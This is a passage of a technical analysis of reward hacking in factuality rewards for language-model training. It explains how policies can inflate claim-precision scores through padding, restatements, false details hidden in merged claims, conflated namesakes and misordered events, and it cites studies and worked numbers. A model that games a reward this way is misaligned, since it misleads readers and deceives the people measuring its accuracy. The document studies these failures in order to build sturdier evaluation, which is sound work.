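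The Marrow biography gets a reward of 0 because one unsupported claim is enough to fail. With a perfect verifier, none of the errors in the earlier table changes that, since each leaves at least one false or half-true claim on the list. Splitting true claims no longer helps, and neither does merging all the false claims into one. But if the decomposer drops all four false claims, or softens all four into true ones, the reward rises from 0 to 1.

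A binary reward is most vulnerable to dropped claims when a response is almost right. Suppose a decomposer drops each false claim independently with a probability of 10%. A response with one false claim would pass 10% of the time. A response with four would pass only 0.01% of the time, because the decomposer would have to drop all four.

*MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the verifier of that name, tested splitting single claims into parts, usually two to four, and counting a claim as supported only if every part was. Splitting barely changed GPT-4's performance and had mixed effects on specialised fact-checking models. With a perfect verifier, splitting would change nothing as long as the parts together mean exactly what the whole claim means.

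With an imperfect verifier, splitting claims can make an all-or-nothing reward harder to earn. If the verifier has a 95% chance of accepting each true claim, and its mistakes are independent, a response with ten true claims passes about 60% of the time. If the decomposer splits those into twenty true claims, the response passes only about 36% of the time. A policy trained on this reward could therefore benefit from writing sentences that the decomposer leaves whole, which is the opposite of the incentive under factual precision.

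### Which errors can training exploit?

Because GRPO subtracts the group mean, only decomposition errors that differ between responses affect training. Suppose again that every verdict is right. Let $R^*_i$ be the reward that response $i$ would get from its reference decomposition, and $e_i$ the decomposer's share for that response. The group-relative advantage is then

$$A_i = (R^*_i - \bar{R}^*) + (e_i - \bar{e})$$

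where the bars denote group means. The part with $R^*$ reinforces better facts, and the part with $e$ reinforces getting a more favourable claim list than the rest of the group.

In this example, four biographies of Marrow each make six true claims and four false ones. Their true precision is equal, so their advantages should all be zero. Response A happens to put two of its false claims in subordinate clauses. The table compares a decomposer that drops two false claims from every response with one that drops false claims only when they appear in subordinate clauses.

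| Response | True precision | Reward if all four lose two false claims | Advantage | Reward if only A loses them | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.1125 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.0375 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.0375 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.0375 |

The decomposer that drops claims from every response makes four times as many errors as the other one, but its errors have no effect on this update. The other decomposer's two errors push the policy towards A's way of writing. If A had benefited by chance, some other response would get the advantage in the next group, and over many groups the effect would be noise. But the subordinate clauses caused the drops, so other responses with the same construction will tend to benefit too, and training will make the construction more common.

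The error cancels only if it changes every reward by the same amount. Making the same number of mistakes in each response is not enough. Suppose the decomposer drops one false claim from every response in a group where two responses have ten claims and two have five, all with a precision of 0.6. The longer responses rise to 6/9, or 0.67, and the shorter ones to 3/4, or 0.75, which gives the shorter responses an advantage of about +0.04 and the longer ones about −0.04. With Chen and colleagues' denominator of T + 1, all four responses would score exactly 0.6, so the error would cancel the penalty that this formula normally places on short answers.

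The original GRPO also divides by the standard deviation (*Multi-Reward Hacking*, 2026). In a group of four equally accurate responses where only A benefits from a decomposition error, A gets an advantage of about +1.73 and the others get about −0.58 each, whether the error raised A's reward by 0.15 or by 0.001. Without the division, A's advantage would be proportional to that increase.

A favourable error can also outweigh a real difference in accuracy. *Multi-Reward Hacking* uses a definition from Skalse and colleagues (2022) that covers this case. Let $J(\pi)$ be the average measured reward of a policy $\pi$, and $J^*(\pi)$ its average true reward. The two rewards form a hackable pair if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

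$$J(\pi) < J(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J^*(\pi) > J^*(\pi')$$

For example, one policy might write plain biographies in which seven of ten claims are true. Another might write biographies in which six of ten are true, but in a style that makes the decomposer drop two false claims. The first policy's measured and true rewards are both 0.70. The second's true reward is 0.60, but its measured reward is 0.75 because six of the eight remaining claims are true. Training on measured reward would therefore favour the less accurate policy. Raising the measured reward without improving what it was meant to measure is called reward hacking.

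There is some evidence that the rate of real decomposition errors varies with the model that wrote the text. With Wanner and colleagues' prompt, 1.3% of the claims extracted from Alpaca 7B's biographies did not follow from the original sentence, compared with 11.1% for Vicuna 13B. When Wanner and colleagues removed such claims and rescored the biographies with the same verifier, ChatGPT's score rose from 48.2% to 55.8%, while Alpaca 7B's barely changed, from 35.0% to 34.9%. If these were the rewards of two responses in one GRPO group, the faulty claims would have narrowed the gap between them by almost eight points.

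This comparison is limited evidence about style because it involves different models, whereas a GRPO group contains several responses from one policy. The biographies also include refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information". The decomposer still extracts claims from these refusals, so some of ChatGPT's rise may come from how often it refused.

Wanner and colleagues tested 84 combinations of writer and decomposition method, and removing the faulty claims raised the score in 80 of them, so claims the decomposer invented usually lowered the score. A policy can still exploit these errors during training by avoiding the sentences that cause them. It might learn to write more simply, which readers may prefer, but its reward would rise without its writing becoming more accurate.

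An all-or-nothing reward makes these differences larger for responses that are nearly correct. If four responses in a group each have nine true claims and one false one, and the decomposer drops the false claim from one response, that response's advantage is +0.075 under factual precision and +0.75 under the all-or-nothing reward.

### When the claim list changes the verdicts

The best claim size depends on the verifier, so a writing style that changes the size of the extracted claims can change the verifier's share of the error as well as the decomposer's. Except in the lenient verifier case, the calculations so far have assumed that the verifier's accuracy doesn't depend on the claim list.

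Hu and colleagues' tests on the FELM answers suggest how large this effect is. GPT-4o-mini, used as the verifier, had a balanced accuracy of 65.3% on undivided answers, 67.3% on VeriScore's lists of about five claims, and 57.9% on FActScore's lists of almost nine. The two methods' lists also differ in ways other than length, so the number of claims may not explain the whole gap.

Lu, Ziems, Dang and Jiang studied claim size more directly in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*. They measure atomicity as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in a claim, so one fact has the value 0, two facts 1 and four facts 2. A higher value therefore means a less atomic claim in the ordinary sense. To build test claims of each size, they started with single facts from human-annotated FActScore data and repeatedly merged them in pairs. They also had GPT-3.5 split single facts into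 partly trivial pieces, such as the claim that a book exists, and gave these the value −1.

For each claim size, the verifier's confidence was measured as the absolute difference between the probabilities it assigned to "True" and "False". Confidence correlated strongly with accuracy across the tests (0.88). Different verifiers were most confident at different sizes. With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B did best on single facts, while a smaller T5 model fine-tuned for this kind of verification did best on claims containing four facts.

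Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to choose the claim size, a method they call dynamic decomposition. For each claim, the network either leaves it whole or has a large language model split it in two. After each split, the verifier judges the new claims, and the network receives the change in average confidence as its reward. The process repeats until the network leaves every remaining claim whole. Training updates only this network, which has 4.73 million parameters, and not the decomposer or the verifier.

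In their abstract, Lu and colleagues report average gains of 0.07 in confidence and 0.12 in accuracy over existing decomposition methods, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The confidence gain is an average for claims with two or four facts, while the accuracy gain is for claims of those sizes written by PerplexityAI, a search-based assistant. For claims written by ChatGPT, they report large gains in confidence but negligible gains in accuracy. They attribute the small accuracy gains to a verifier too weak for these more complex claims.

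Their results table is less favourable than that. It has six comparisons for ChatGPT's claims, covering two claim sizes and three ways of prompting the verifier. Dynamic decomposition was less accurate than the average of the four existing methods in five of them, and 0.11 lower on average across all six. For four-fact claims with retrieved evidence, it had the highest confidence of the five methods, at 0.644, but its accuracy was 0.652, while the other four ranged from 0.809 to 0.887. The network had learned to produce claims that the verifier judged more confidently, but the combined verdicts were wrong more often.

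## Can a policy raise its score by repeating itself or stating the obvious?

A decomposer that cuts each of Marrow's true claims in two raises her biography's precision from 0.60 to 0.75. The policy can get the same rise on its own by adding six sentences that are almost certain to be true:

> Dundee was her birthplace. She was born in the city of Dundee. Her place of birth was Dundee. Some people knew her. She had certain abilities. She had a reputation.

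The biography now yields 16 extracted claims, 12 of them supported. All four errors are still there, and the reader has learned nothing new.

The three sentences about Dundee are restatements. A decomposer that works sentence by sentence correctly extracts a birthplace from each, but the pipeline then joins the lists and counts one fact four times. A decomposer can also inflate the count from a single sentence by splitting one fact into overlapping claims, as FActScore's did with John Nash's degrees. Comparing the claims with one another would solve both problems by letting the pipeline count only distinct pieces of information.

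That comparison wouldn't catch "Some people knew her", because the rest of the biography doesn't state it. A careful human would list it as a claim, and a perfect verifier would accept it. The sentence earns credit even when the decomposition is correct, because factual precision gives a trivially true claim the same weight as a claim about where she was born.

### What padding pays

Adding $k$ supported claims moves precision from $F/T$ to $(F+k)/(T+k)$. The gain is

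$$\frac{F+k}{T+k}-\frac{F}{T}=\frac{T(F+k)-F(T+k)}{T(T+k)}=\frac{k(T-F)}{T(T+k)}$$

Since $T-F$ is the number of unsupported claims, padding raises precision unless every claim is already supported. For Marrow, the gain is (6 × 4)/(10 × 16), or 0.15. Four added claims bring the biography's precision to 10/14, or 0.71, which is more than the 0.70 it would get from correcting one error. The returns then diminish, with 30 added claims needed to reach 0.90 and 70 to reach 0.95.

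The padding doesn't have to be entirely true, because precision rises whenever the supported share of the added claims, $q$, is greater than $F/T$. A policy whose biographies are 60% accurate would therefore raise its precision by adding any kind of sentence that it gets right 70% of the time.

Chen and colleagues divide by T + 1, which changes the result at perfect precision. Their optional detail term, λ log(1 + F), also pays for padding, and they tried it at λ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1. Adding six supported claims has these effects:

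| Response before padding | Change in F/(T+1) | Change in detail term, λ = 0.01 | Change in detail term, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marrow biography (F = 6, T = 10) | +0.160 | +0.006 | +0.062 |
| Ten claims, all supported | +0.032 | +0.004 | +0.044 |
| Fifty claims, all supported | +0.002 | +0.001 | +0.011 |

For an inaccurate response, most of the incentive comes from the precision term. For an error-free response, the detail term provides more of it than the precision term once the response has about ten claims (at λ = 0.1) or about a hundred (at λ = 0.01).

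The reward's relevance comparison might discourage padding, because a judge could well prefer the shorter biography. But losing that comparison lowers the reward by only 0.1. With λ = 0, the padded biography would get 0.706 even if it lost, more than the 0.645 the original would get for winning.

VeriScore's recall measure increases the reward for padding even further. With K = 26, the six sentences raise Marrow's recall from 6/26 to 12/26 and the combined score from 0.33 to 0.57. Amatya and colleagues confirm that VeriScore credits supported claims even when they are irrelevant or repeated, and found irrelevant ones in trained policies' answers.

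### Models taught to pad

*CORE* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well repetitive or obvious text scores. In one example, an ordinary machine-written biography of the footballer Adil Rami had a factual precision of 81.5%. When the prompt asked instead for something tautological about Rami, repeated in paraphrase, the resulting text scored 100%.

They then trained models to write like this by default. They wrote uninformative and repetitive sample texts by hand for five people, and used these to prompt Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, to produce many more. The uninformative samples state that a person exists, can breathe and won't live forever. One repetitive sample states an actress's Indian nationality in twenty ways. Finally, they fine-tuned Mistral and GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, to produce each style when given FActScore's plain request for a biography.

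The biographies cover people from a new set of 1,024, balanced by region and by how well known they are, with 112 held back for testing. Jiang and colleagues also tried other subjects, other decomposition prompts and SAFE. Each table cell gives the factual precision in per cent before and then after their filter, Core, removes repetitive and uninformative claims.

| Subject and metric | Mistral, ordinary | Mistral, uninformative | Mistral, repetitive | GPT-2, uninformative | GPT-2, repetitive |
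|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies, FActScore | 54.0 → 49.6 | 83.0 → 36.2 | 78.0 → 21.9 | 82.2 → 0.7 | 35.4 → 5.4 |
| Biographies, FActScore with Wanner and colleagues' prompt | 53.9 → 48.3 | 75.9 → 43.6 | 78.1 → 26.0 | 78.1 → 2.2 | 40.5 → 7.3 |
| Biographies, SAFE | 61.7 → 61.3 | 84.8 → 29.6 | 80.6 → 14.5 | 70.3 → 0.4 | 36.0 → 4.4 |
| Culture and entertainment, FActScore | 81.5 → 79.7 | 88.7 → 40.4 | 87.9 → 26.4 | 87.1 → 3.4 | 72.7 → 1.0 |
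| Geography, FActScore | 79.9 → 78.3 | 86.7 → 53.7 | 84.9 → 32.7 | 75.8 → 1.7 | 80.7 → 1.2 |
| Medicine, SAFE | 83.4 → 71.3 | 83.6 → 4.2 | 87.3 → 1.8 | 49.5 → 0.0 | 39.5 → 0.1 |

On biographies, the gain is large under every metric. Mistral's FActScore rises by 29 points when it writes uninformative text and by 24 when it repeats itself. GPT-2 has far less factual knowledge than Mistral, yet its uninformative biographies score 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones.

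Wanner and colleagues' prompt splits text into finer claims, but this offers little protection against repetition because it can't remove a restatement that the policy has written as a separate sentence.

GPT-2's repetitive biographies are the clearest exception, scoring only 35.4%. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a model must know something about a person to benefit from repetition. If GPT-2 picks the wrong profession and repeats it twenty times, the list contains twenty unsupported claims. But the table has no scores for GPT-2's ordinary biographies, which could be even lower, so the result doesn't quite show that repetition failed for GPT-2.

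A policy that repeats a claim in new words will sometimes make a different claim by accident, and that claim may be false. For example, one of the twenty sentences about the actress's nationality states that she is of Indian descent, which doesn't follow from Indian citizenship.

The gains are much smaller where ordinary text already scores well. In medicine, uninformative text scores 83.6%, compared with 83.4% for ordinary answers. This fits the rule that padding raises the score only when it is more accurate than the text around it.

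The attack worked less well in a smaller test that used VeriScore's decomposer and covered only geography. Mistral's ordinary text scored 78.7%, its repetitive text 78.9% and its uninformative text 67.4%. VeriScore's decomposer is instructed to extract only verifiable claims, so it may have left out many of the safest trivial ones, although Jiang and colleagues don't examine why the score fell. The result matters for training because Chen and colleagues' reward uses VeriScore. But a test on one subject with a high starting score is weak evidence about biographies, where Mistral's score has much more room to rise.

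The comparison also doesn't cleanly separate repetition from triviality. The prompts for both styles ask for trivially true facts and allow repetition, and they differ only in their examples. Some of the uninformative examples also repeat that the person exists.

### Hiding errors under padding

Because a response that was all padding would be easy to spot, Jiang and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they added padding to ordinary biographies they had made less accurate.

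They extracted the supported claims from Mistral's biographies and had GPT-3.5 turn each one into a false claim with a probability of one half. GPT-4o merged the results into readable text. They then appended up to ten sentences from the fine-tuned models.

| Biography | FActScore, uninformative padding | With Core | FActScore, repetitive padding | With Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 54.0 | 49.6 | 54.0 | 49.6 |
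| With added errors | 47.7 | 41.0 | 47.7 | 41.0 |
| Errors + 2 sentences | 50.4 | 41.5 | 50.3 | 42.1 |
| Errors + 6 sentences | 54.2 | 42.1 | 53.8 | 42.7 |
| Errors + 10 sentences | 57.0 | 42.2 | 56.2 | 43.0 |

Adding six uninformative sentences or eight repetitive ones was enough to raise the corrupted biographies' scores above those of the originals. If a padded biography and its original had been two responses in one GRPO group, training would have favoured the padded one, despite its added errors. The gains shrink as the formula predicts, from 2.7 points for the first two uninformative sentences to 1.2 for the last two.

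On culture and entertainment, the originals scored 81.5% and the corrupted versions 72.4%. The corrupted versions needed fifty uninformative sentences to overtake the originals, reaching 82.2%. Beating a higher score takes more padding, so a length limit would probably protect an accurate policy's reward better than an inaccurate one's.

### How Core selects claims

Core runs between the decomposer and the verifier, and uses entailment to select which claims from the full extracted list should count. Claim A entails claim B if B must be true whenever A is. For example, "Marrow was born in Dundee in 1874" entails "Marrow was born in Dundee", and two restatements of the same claim entail each other.

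Let $x_i$ be 1 if Core keeps claim $i$ and 0 if it drops it, and let $w_i$ be the weight of that claim. Core solves

$$\max_x \sum_{i=1}^{T} w_i x_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_i + x_j \le 1 \text{ if either of claims } i, j \text{ entails the other}$$

This is an integer program, an optimisation problem in which the variables must be whole numbers. The constraint prevents Core from keeping two claims if verifying one would settle the other.

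Core also limits claims that the decomposer invented by requiring at least a share $\alpha$ of the kept claims to follow from their source sentences. The program enforces this with the constraint $\sum a_i x_i \le 0$, where $a_i$ is $\alpha - 1$ for a claim that follows from its sentence and $\alpha$ for one that doesn't. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, these values are −0.2 and 0.8, so Core must keep at least four faithful claims for every invented one.

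With equal weights, the program would keep as many claims as possible, without favoring detailed claims over vague ones. For example, a decomposer might extract three claims from a sentence about Michael Collins: he was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11 in 1969, he was the Command Module Pilot, and he was a pilot. Each claim entails the ones after it, so Core can keep only one, and with equal weights it could keep any of the three.

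Jiang and colleagues therefore weight each claim by how surprising it is. They start from a short list $H$ of statements that are likely to be true of anyone who has a biography, such as that the person exists, breathes, is famous and has some abilities. A language model fine-tuned to estimate probabilities judges how likely the claim $c$ is, given each statement $h$ on that list. The weight is

$$w(c) = \min_{h \in H} \left[-\log P(c \mid h)\right] - \varepsilon$$

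where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. If a statement on the list makes the claim certain, the logarithm is zero and the weight is $-\varepsilon$. Keeping the claim would then lower the total, so Core drops it. A second model, which makes simple entailment judgments, sets the logarithm part to zero whenever it finds that a statement on the list entails the claim.

If Core made no mistakes on the padded Marrow biography, it would keep one of the four claims about Dundee and drop the three trivial ones. That would leave the original ten claims and a precision of 0.60. Padding would then neither raise nor lower the score. Importance weights and per-claim penalties are other ways to change the incentive to pad.

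### The coin example

The weights also address the trick of listing every possible answer. Suppose a coin landed heads, and a decomposer extracts three claims from a response: that the coin landed heads, that it landed tails, and that it landed both heads and tails. The last claim entails the other two, so Core must keep either the combined claim or the two separate ones.

With equal weights, Core would keep the two separate claims, one of which is true, for a precision of 50%. Heads and tails each have a probability of 1/2, so with informativeness weights each weighs log 2, or 0.69, and together they weigh 1.39. The combined claim is almost impossible. If the model gives it a probability of 0.01, it weighs 4.61, so Core keeps it instead. The verifier rejects it, and precision is 0.

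In general, if a claim $c_1$ splits into $c_2$ and $c_3$, Core prefers the undivided claim when

$$P(c_1 \mid H) < P(c_2 \mid H) \cdot P(c_3 \mid H)$$

ignoring the small constant. The defence works only if the decomposer puts the combined claim on the list. A policy that was unsure of Marrow's birth year could write "She was born in 1871" in one paragraph and "She was born in 1874" in another. A decomposer that reads one sentence at a time would never combine them. Neither year entails the other, so Core would keep both, and the response would get one supported claim out of two for what is really a guess.

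### How far Core can be trusted

Core removes the advantage of both styles in every row of the main results, and none of the padded biographies in the corruption test outscores the originals after Core filters them. Jiang and colleagues caution that Core can't guarantee protection against every kind of adversarial text, and that its accuracy depends on the models that judge entailment and probability. Swapping the entailment model barely changed the scores of ordinary biographies, with correlations of 0.98 or more. This comparison doesn't cover text from a policy under training, which might suit one entailment model much better than another.

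The list of obvious statements also involves some judgment. For biographies, it includes statements that the person is famous or a star. Those aren't true of everyone, so Core could drop a substantive claim about fame, whether it was right or wrong.

Core also removes claims from ordinary text, often for good reason. A decomposer can produce repetitive claims even when the policy doesn't repeat itself. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a passage by Mistral about North Sentinel Island, from which the decomposer extracted 80 claims. These include separate claims about the islanders' long history of attacking, of killing, and of attacking and killing. Another claim reads only "Despite the risks." Core changed this passage's factual precision by more than 80%.

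A small human study gives weaker support. One annotator rated 40 ordinary texts by Mistral. Core had removed a large share of the claims from half of these texts and a small share from the other half. The heavily filtered texts averaged 2.85 for repetitiveness and 1.70 for triviality, compared with 2.80 and 1.50 for the others. Jiang and colleagues see a good correlation, but differences this small between two groups of 20 are weak evidence. The overall repetitiveness score of 2.83 is more useful, because it is close to their description of a text that repeats a few facts in different forms.

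### Would reinforcement learning find this?

Jiang and colleagues showed that padded text is easy to produce and scores well. But they taught their models to pad by supervised fine-tuning on examples, and didn't use the factuality score in that training. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a policy trained to raise its reward would learn to pad without examples.

A policy could plausibly learn to repeat itself through training. GRPO can only reinforce what the policy already writes, but ordinary text already contains some repetition, and a single restatement is enough to raise the score. Suppose four biographies of Marrow all have a precision of 6/10, and one of them then restates a true claim. Its precision rises to 7/11, which gives it an advantage of +0.027 over the group mean. Each further restatement raises precision a little more, so training could build up the habit gradually.

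A policy can also raise its score by leaving out false claims. In Marrow's biography, leaving out one false claim adds about twice as much to precision as one restatement. For a ten-claim response, however, the restatement adds more when precision is below 0.45. Many biographies are in that range. Amatya and colleagues measured an average precision of 0.351 for untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with about 28 claims per biography. At those averages, adding a true claim raises precision by about 0.023, and removing a false one raises it by about 0.013. It may also be easier for the policy to repeat a high-confidence claim than to identify which of its other claims are wrong.

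Models trained with other rewards have learned both to repeat themselves and to state the obvious. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a model to write very long texts, describes paraphrased repetition as a common form of reward hacking in such training. But its rewards were for length and style, so repetition raised the score without being counted as additional supported claims.

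Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, used a reward closer to a factuality reward. They trained Qwen3.5-9B to answer questions from retrieved passages and rewarded it for the share of its sentences that the passages supported. Their pipeline has no decomposer. They call a sentence vacuous if the question alone supports it, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

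On one set of questions, 21.5% of the model's sentences were vacuous before training. Ordinary GRPO lowered this to 18.1%, because copying sentences from the passages earned more reward. When Pham and colleagues penalised copying, the vacuous share rose to 67.4%. The model also declined to answer 64.5% of the questions, so refusals may account for part of that rise. Still, the penalty did shift the policy towards safe, nearly empty sentences, and this happened without any decomposition error.

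## Can false content be written so that it is never checked on its own?

Padding leaves every false claim on the list, where the verifier can still reject it. But a response can also contain a false statement that is never extracted as its own claim. If the false statement about the Kirkwood Medal stays in the Marrow biography but is not extracted, precision rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

The policy would also get 0.67 by deleting the medal, which would actually improve the answer. Factual precision therefore doesn't reward hiding a false statement over leaving it out. The incentive to hide it must come from another part of the reward. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, both versions earn 0.6 from the precision term. But the medal makes Marrow sound more distinguished, and if that is enough to win the comparison with the reference answer, the reward is 0.7.

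### False details joined to true ones

Here is a sentence with a false detail in a subordinate clause:

> Elspeth Marrow, who taught at a girls' school in Leith, died in Perth.

The reference decomposition has two claims, one about Leith and one about Perth. A decomposer that merges them returns a single item:

- Elspeth Marrow, who taught at a girls' school in Leith, died in Perth.

A list of activities can have the same effect, as in "She studied in Glasgow, taught in Leith and died in Perth." By design, VeriScore keeps modifiers in the same claim as the event they describe, so a policy could attach false modifiers to true events without causing any decomposition error.

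The merge hides the school only if the verifier also accepts the claim on partial evidence. In the earlier calculation, merging helped only if the verifier did this more than 40% of the time. The decomposer alone is at fault only when it merges false claims with one another.

*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* analyses an error in which both the decomposer and the verifier failed. A biography stated that the missionary doctor Howard Taylor attended the Royal College of Surgeons, where he received three high honours in his postgraduate studies. The decomposer did not split the sentence. The evidence described Taylor as a Fellow of the College who had received three high honours, and the verifier accepted the claim, treating fellowship as proof of attendance. The human label was "not supported", although the paper describes this label as debatable.

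A second case shows that a verifier can accept a false claim even when it is checked on its own. A sentence said that the footballer Mauro Icardi was on loan from both Paris Saint-Germain and the Argentina national team. This time the decomposer split the sentence properly, and one of the resulting claims was "Mauro Icardi is on loan from the Argentina national team." National teams don't loan out players, but the verifier accepted the claim. The paper attributes this to the verifier's lack of world knowledge. It describes the acceptance of composite claims as a recurring pattern but gives no count.

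The verifier's instructions can require evidence to support every part of a claim. Marinescu, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025) used a prompt with this rule for VeriScore's verifier and reproduce the prompt in *FactReasoner*. A verifier that followed the rule would reject the merged sentence about Marrow.

However, strict verifiers can reject true claims. Marinescu and colleagues tested several verification prompts on 157 ChatGPT biographies, each with about 31 claims written and labelled by people, who marked an average of 20 per biography as supported. With Wikipedia as the evidence, Llama 3.1 70B judged 19 claims supported when given FActScore's short true-or-false question, but only 12 when given VeriScore's prompt. With Google results as the evidence, it judged 23 supported with either prompt. VeriScore's prompt was therefore much too strict with Wikipedia and slightly too lenient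 with Google results. The claims were mostly single facts, so the test doesn't measure how often the verifier wrongly accepts a merged claim with either prompt.

Merging claims can also affect which evidence the verifier receives. If the merged claim is used as the search query, one that mentions a death in Perth and a school in Leith may return only pages about the death. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* suggests this explanation for how dynamic decomposition performed on 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. That method, which trains a small network to decide when to split, left these long answers in fewer than two pieces on average. It accepted 93.7% of the supported answers but caught only 8.0% of the unsupported ones. The paper's own decomposer produced about 31 claims per answer and caught 50.0% of the unsupported answers, but it accepted only 61.1% of the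 supported ones.

The comparison is suggestive at best, because the two systems used different verifiers and neither was much better than chance overall (balanced accuracies of 50.9% and 55.5%).

None of this shows a policy learning to merge. The texts came from ChatGPT, Copilot and similar assistants, and the paper's trained models were decomposers. When a decomposer was rewarded only for correct formatting and for helping the verifier reach the right verdict, the average number of claims it wrote for the FELM answers fell from 5.05 to 3.40. Training a decomposer can therefore produce coarser lists, but the experiment doesn't test whether a policy would find sentences that a fixed decomposer leaves whole.

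### False links between true claims

Splitting every sentence as finely as possible would separate Leith from Perth. But a response also conveys how its claims relate to one another, and fine splitting tends to lose this information. Suppose Marrow studied in Glasgow in her twenties, long before her book came out, and the policy writes:

> Elspeth Marrow published *Mosses of the Tay*. She then went to study at the University of Glasgow.

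The decomposer returns:

- Elspeth Marrow published *Mosses of the Tay*.
- Elspeth Marrow studied at the University of Glasgow.

Both claims are true, so precision is 2/2. But a reader will think that Marrow went to university after writing the book, and perhaps because of it. No verifier can correct this, because the list of claims doesn't include the order of events.

Some training methods have this weakness because of how they score responses. *FactAlign* (2024), which aims to make long answers more factual, scores a response by combining separate verdicts on its atomic statements.

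#### Two people with one name

*Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) studies text that wrongly treats two people as one. Asked for a biography of Dick Hanley, the name of both a swimmer and an American football coach, the open model Llama-2-13b-chat wrote a paragraph about a single man with the swimmer's birth year, 1936, and the coach's death year, 1970. Wikipedia supports every claim in the paragraph, so its FActScore is 100%, but no such person existed.

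To see how common this is, Chiang and Lee collected 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, shared by an average of 4.6 people each. For each name, they gave the models the five best-matching Wikipedia passages and asked for a biography based only on them.

They also proposed a corrected metric, D-FActScore, which adds two steps to FActScore. It first groups the claims that a reader without outside knowledge would take to be about the same person. It then finds the Wikipedia article that best matches each group and checks the whole group against that article alone. If $g$ is a group of claims and $e_g$ is the person matched to it, the score is

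$$\text{D-FActScore} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{g}\sum_{a \in g} \mathbb{1}[\text{the article on } e_g \text{ supports claim } a]$$

In the Hanley biography, all the claims belong to one group. If that group is matched to the swimmer's article, the date of death becomes unsupported. Another generated biography combined three men named John Hemming into one historian with a degree in physics. It scored 100% on FActScore and 71% on D-FActScore.

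Three annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models. Chiang and Lee compared these scores with those of an automatic version based on GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. The table gives all scores as percentages.

| Model | FActScore, human | D-FActScore, human | FActScore, automatic | D-FActScore, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 98.7 | 96.3 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8 | 78.4 | 95.3 | 86.4 |
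| Tulu-v2-13b-dpo | 91.9 | 83.2 | 95.8 | 88.5 |

In the human labels, Llama scores higher than Tulu, another open model, on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Chiang and Lee explain that Llama copied sentences from the passages well, which made its individual claims accurate, but was worse at keeping namesakes apart. If D-FActScore is closer to the truth, the two models fit the earlier definition of a hackable pair, since training on FActScore would favour Llama even though it misleads readers more. The reversal appears only in the human labels, because the automatic FActScore already puts Tulu half a point ahead.

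The automatic D-FActScore also misses much of the problem. Counting identity lowers Llama's score by 16.4 points with human labels but by only 8.9 with the automatic version. A reward based on the automatic version would therefore penalise mixed identities too lightly, though still more than FActScore does.

A policy could exploit this kind of error, because true claims about a namesake add to F just as padding does. If the policy has learned little about the right Marrow, it could fill out her biography with facts about another one. A pipeline that always gives its verifier the article on the right person would reject those facts. A web search is less reliable, because a query about Dick Hanley's death in 1970 will find the coach even if the biography is supposed to describe a different Hanley.

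#### True events in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested false links of order and cause between events. In their opening example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. Telling the outing first makes it look like the cause of the violence and shifts the blame onto Amy, even though every event happened.

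The MontageLie benchmark contains texts that present events in a false order, based on 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into a chronological list of events, and a program shuffled the list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new text from the shuffled list, with instructions to present each event as happening after the previous ones. It was given the events one at a time because it often failed to keep the false order when it saw the whole list at once.

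The program controlled how far each text departed from the true order by counting inversions, which are pairs of events in the wrong order. For $n$ events, the degree of shuffling is

$$D = \frac{\text{number of inversions}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events reverses one pair and gives D = 0.1. Each summary yielded four lies, ranging from "easy" (D between 0.80 and 0.90) to "extreme hard" (0.05 to 0.15), where the order is almost right. People checked 200 of the lies and judged that at least 96% at every level changed the meaning of the summary and at least 98% left the core events intact.

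Zheng and colleagues then gave various evaluators the original summaries and the lies, along with the full source text. They measured AUC-ROC, the probability that an evaluator scores an accurate text above a false one, which is 50% for random guessing.

| Evaluator | Unit it checks | Easy lies | Extreme hard lies | Average over four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | whole text | 68.8% | 58.6% | 64.2% |
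| AlignScore | sentence | 56.5% | 56.3% | 56.6% |
| SummaC-Conv | sentence | 56.5% | 55.7% | 55.9% |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | atomic fact | 50.9% | 49.7% | 50.5% |

FActScore did no better than guessing, even on the easy lies, where at least 80% of the pairs are in the wrong order. The same language model did considerably better, at 64%, when it judged the whole text, so the loss seems to come from the decomposition rather than the model. But 64% is still poor, so replacing the claim list with a single overall judgement would not solve the problem.

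Zheng and colleagues propose an alternative, DoveScore, which separates descriptive facts from events and checks both the truth of each item and the order of the events. They report that it outperforms existing fine-grained methods by more than 8%. Since none of those methods averaged above 57%, many lies must still go undetected.

A score at the level of guessing means that the reward gives no useful training signal about the order of events. The reward wouldn't correct a policy that scrambled events, but any incentive to scramble them would have to come from elsewhere, such as a judge who prefers a tidy story of causes and effects to a plain list of events. Even then, a biography that dates each event correctly can't easily mislead readers about their order.

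Neither study trained a policy on a factuality score. Zheng and colleagues instructed a model to write the lies in their study. Chiang and Lee didn't ask for text that mixes identities, so their result is somewhat stronger evidence that models produce such text in ordinary use, but it doesn't show that a reward caused it.

Checking order or identity also misses other relations. Chiang and Lee's example is a sentence claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true and belong to the right entities, so D-FActScore would not penalize the sentence if the decomposer dropped the "because".

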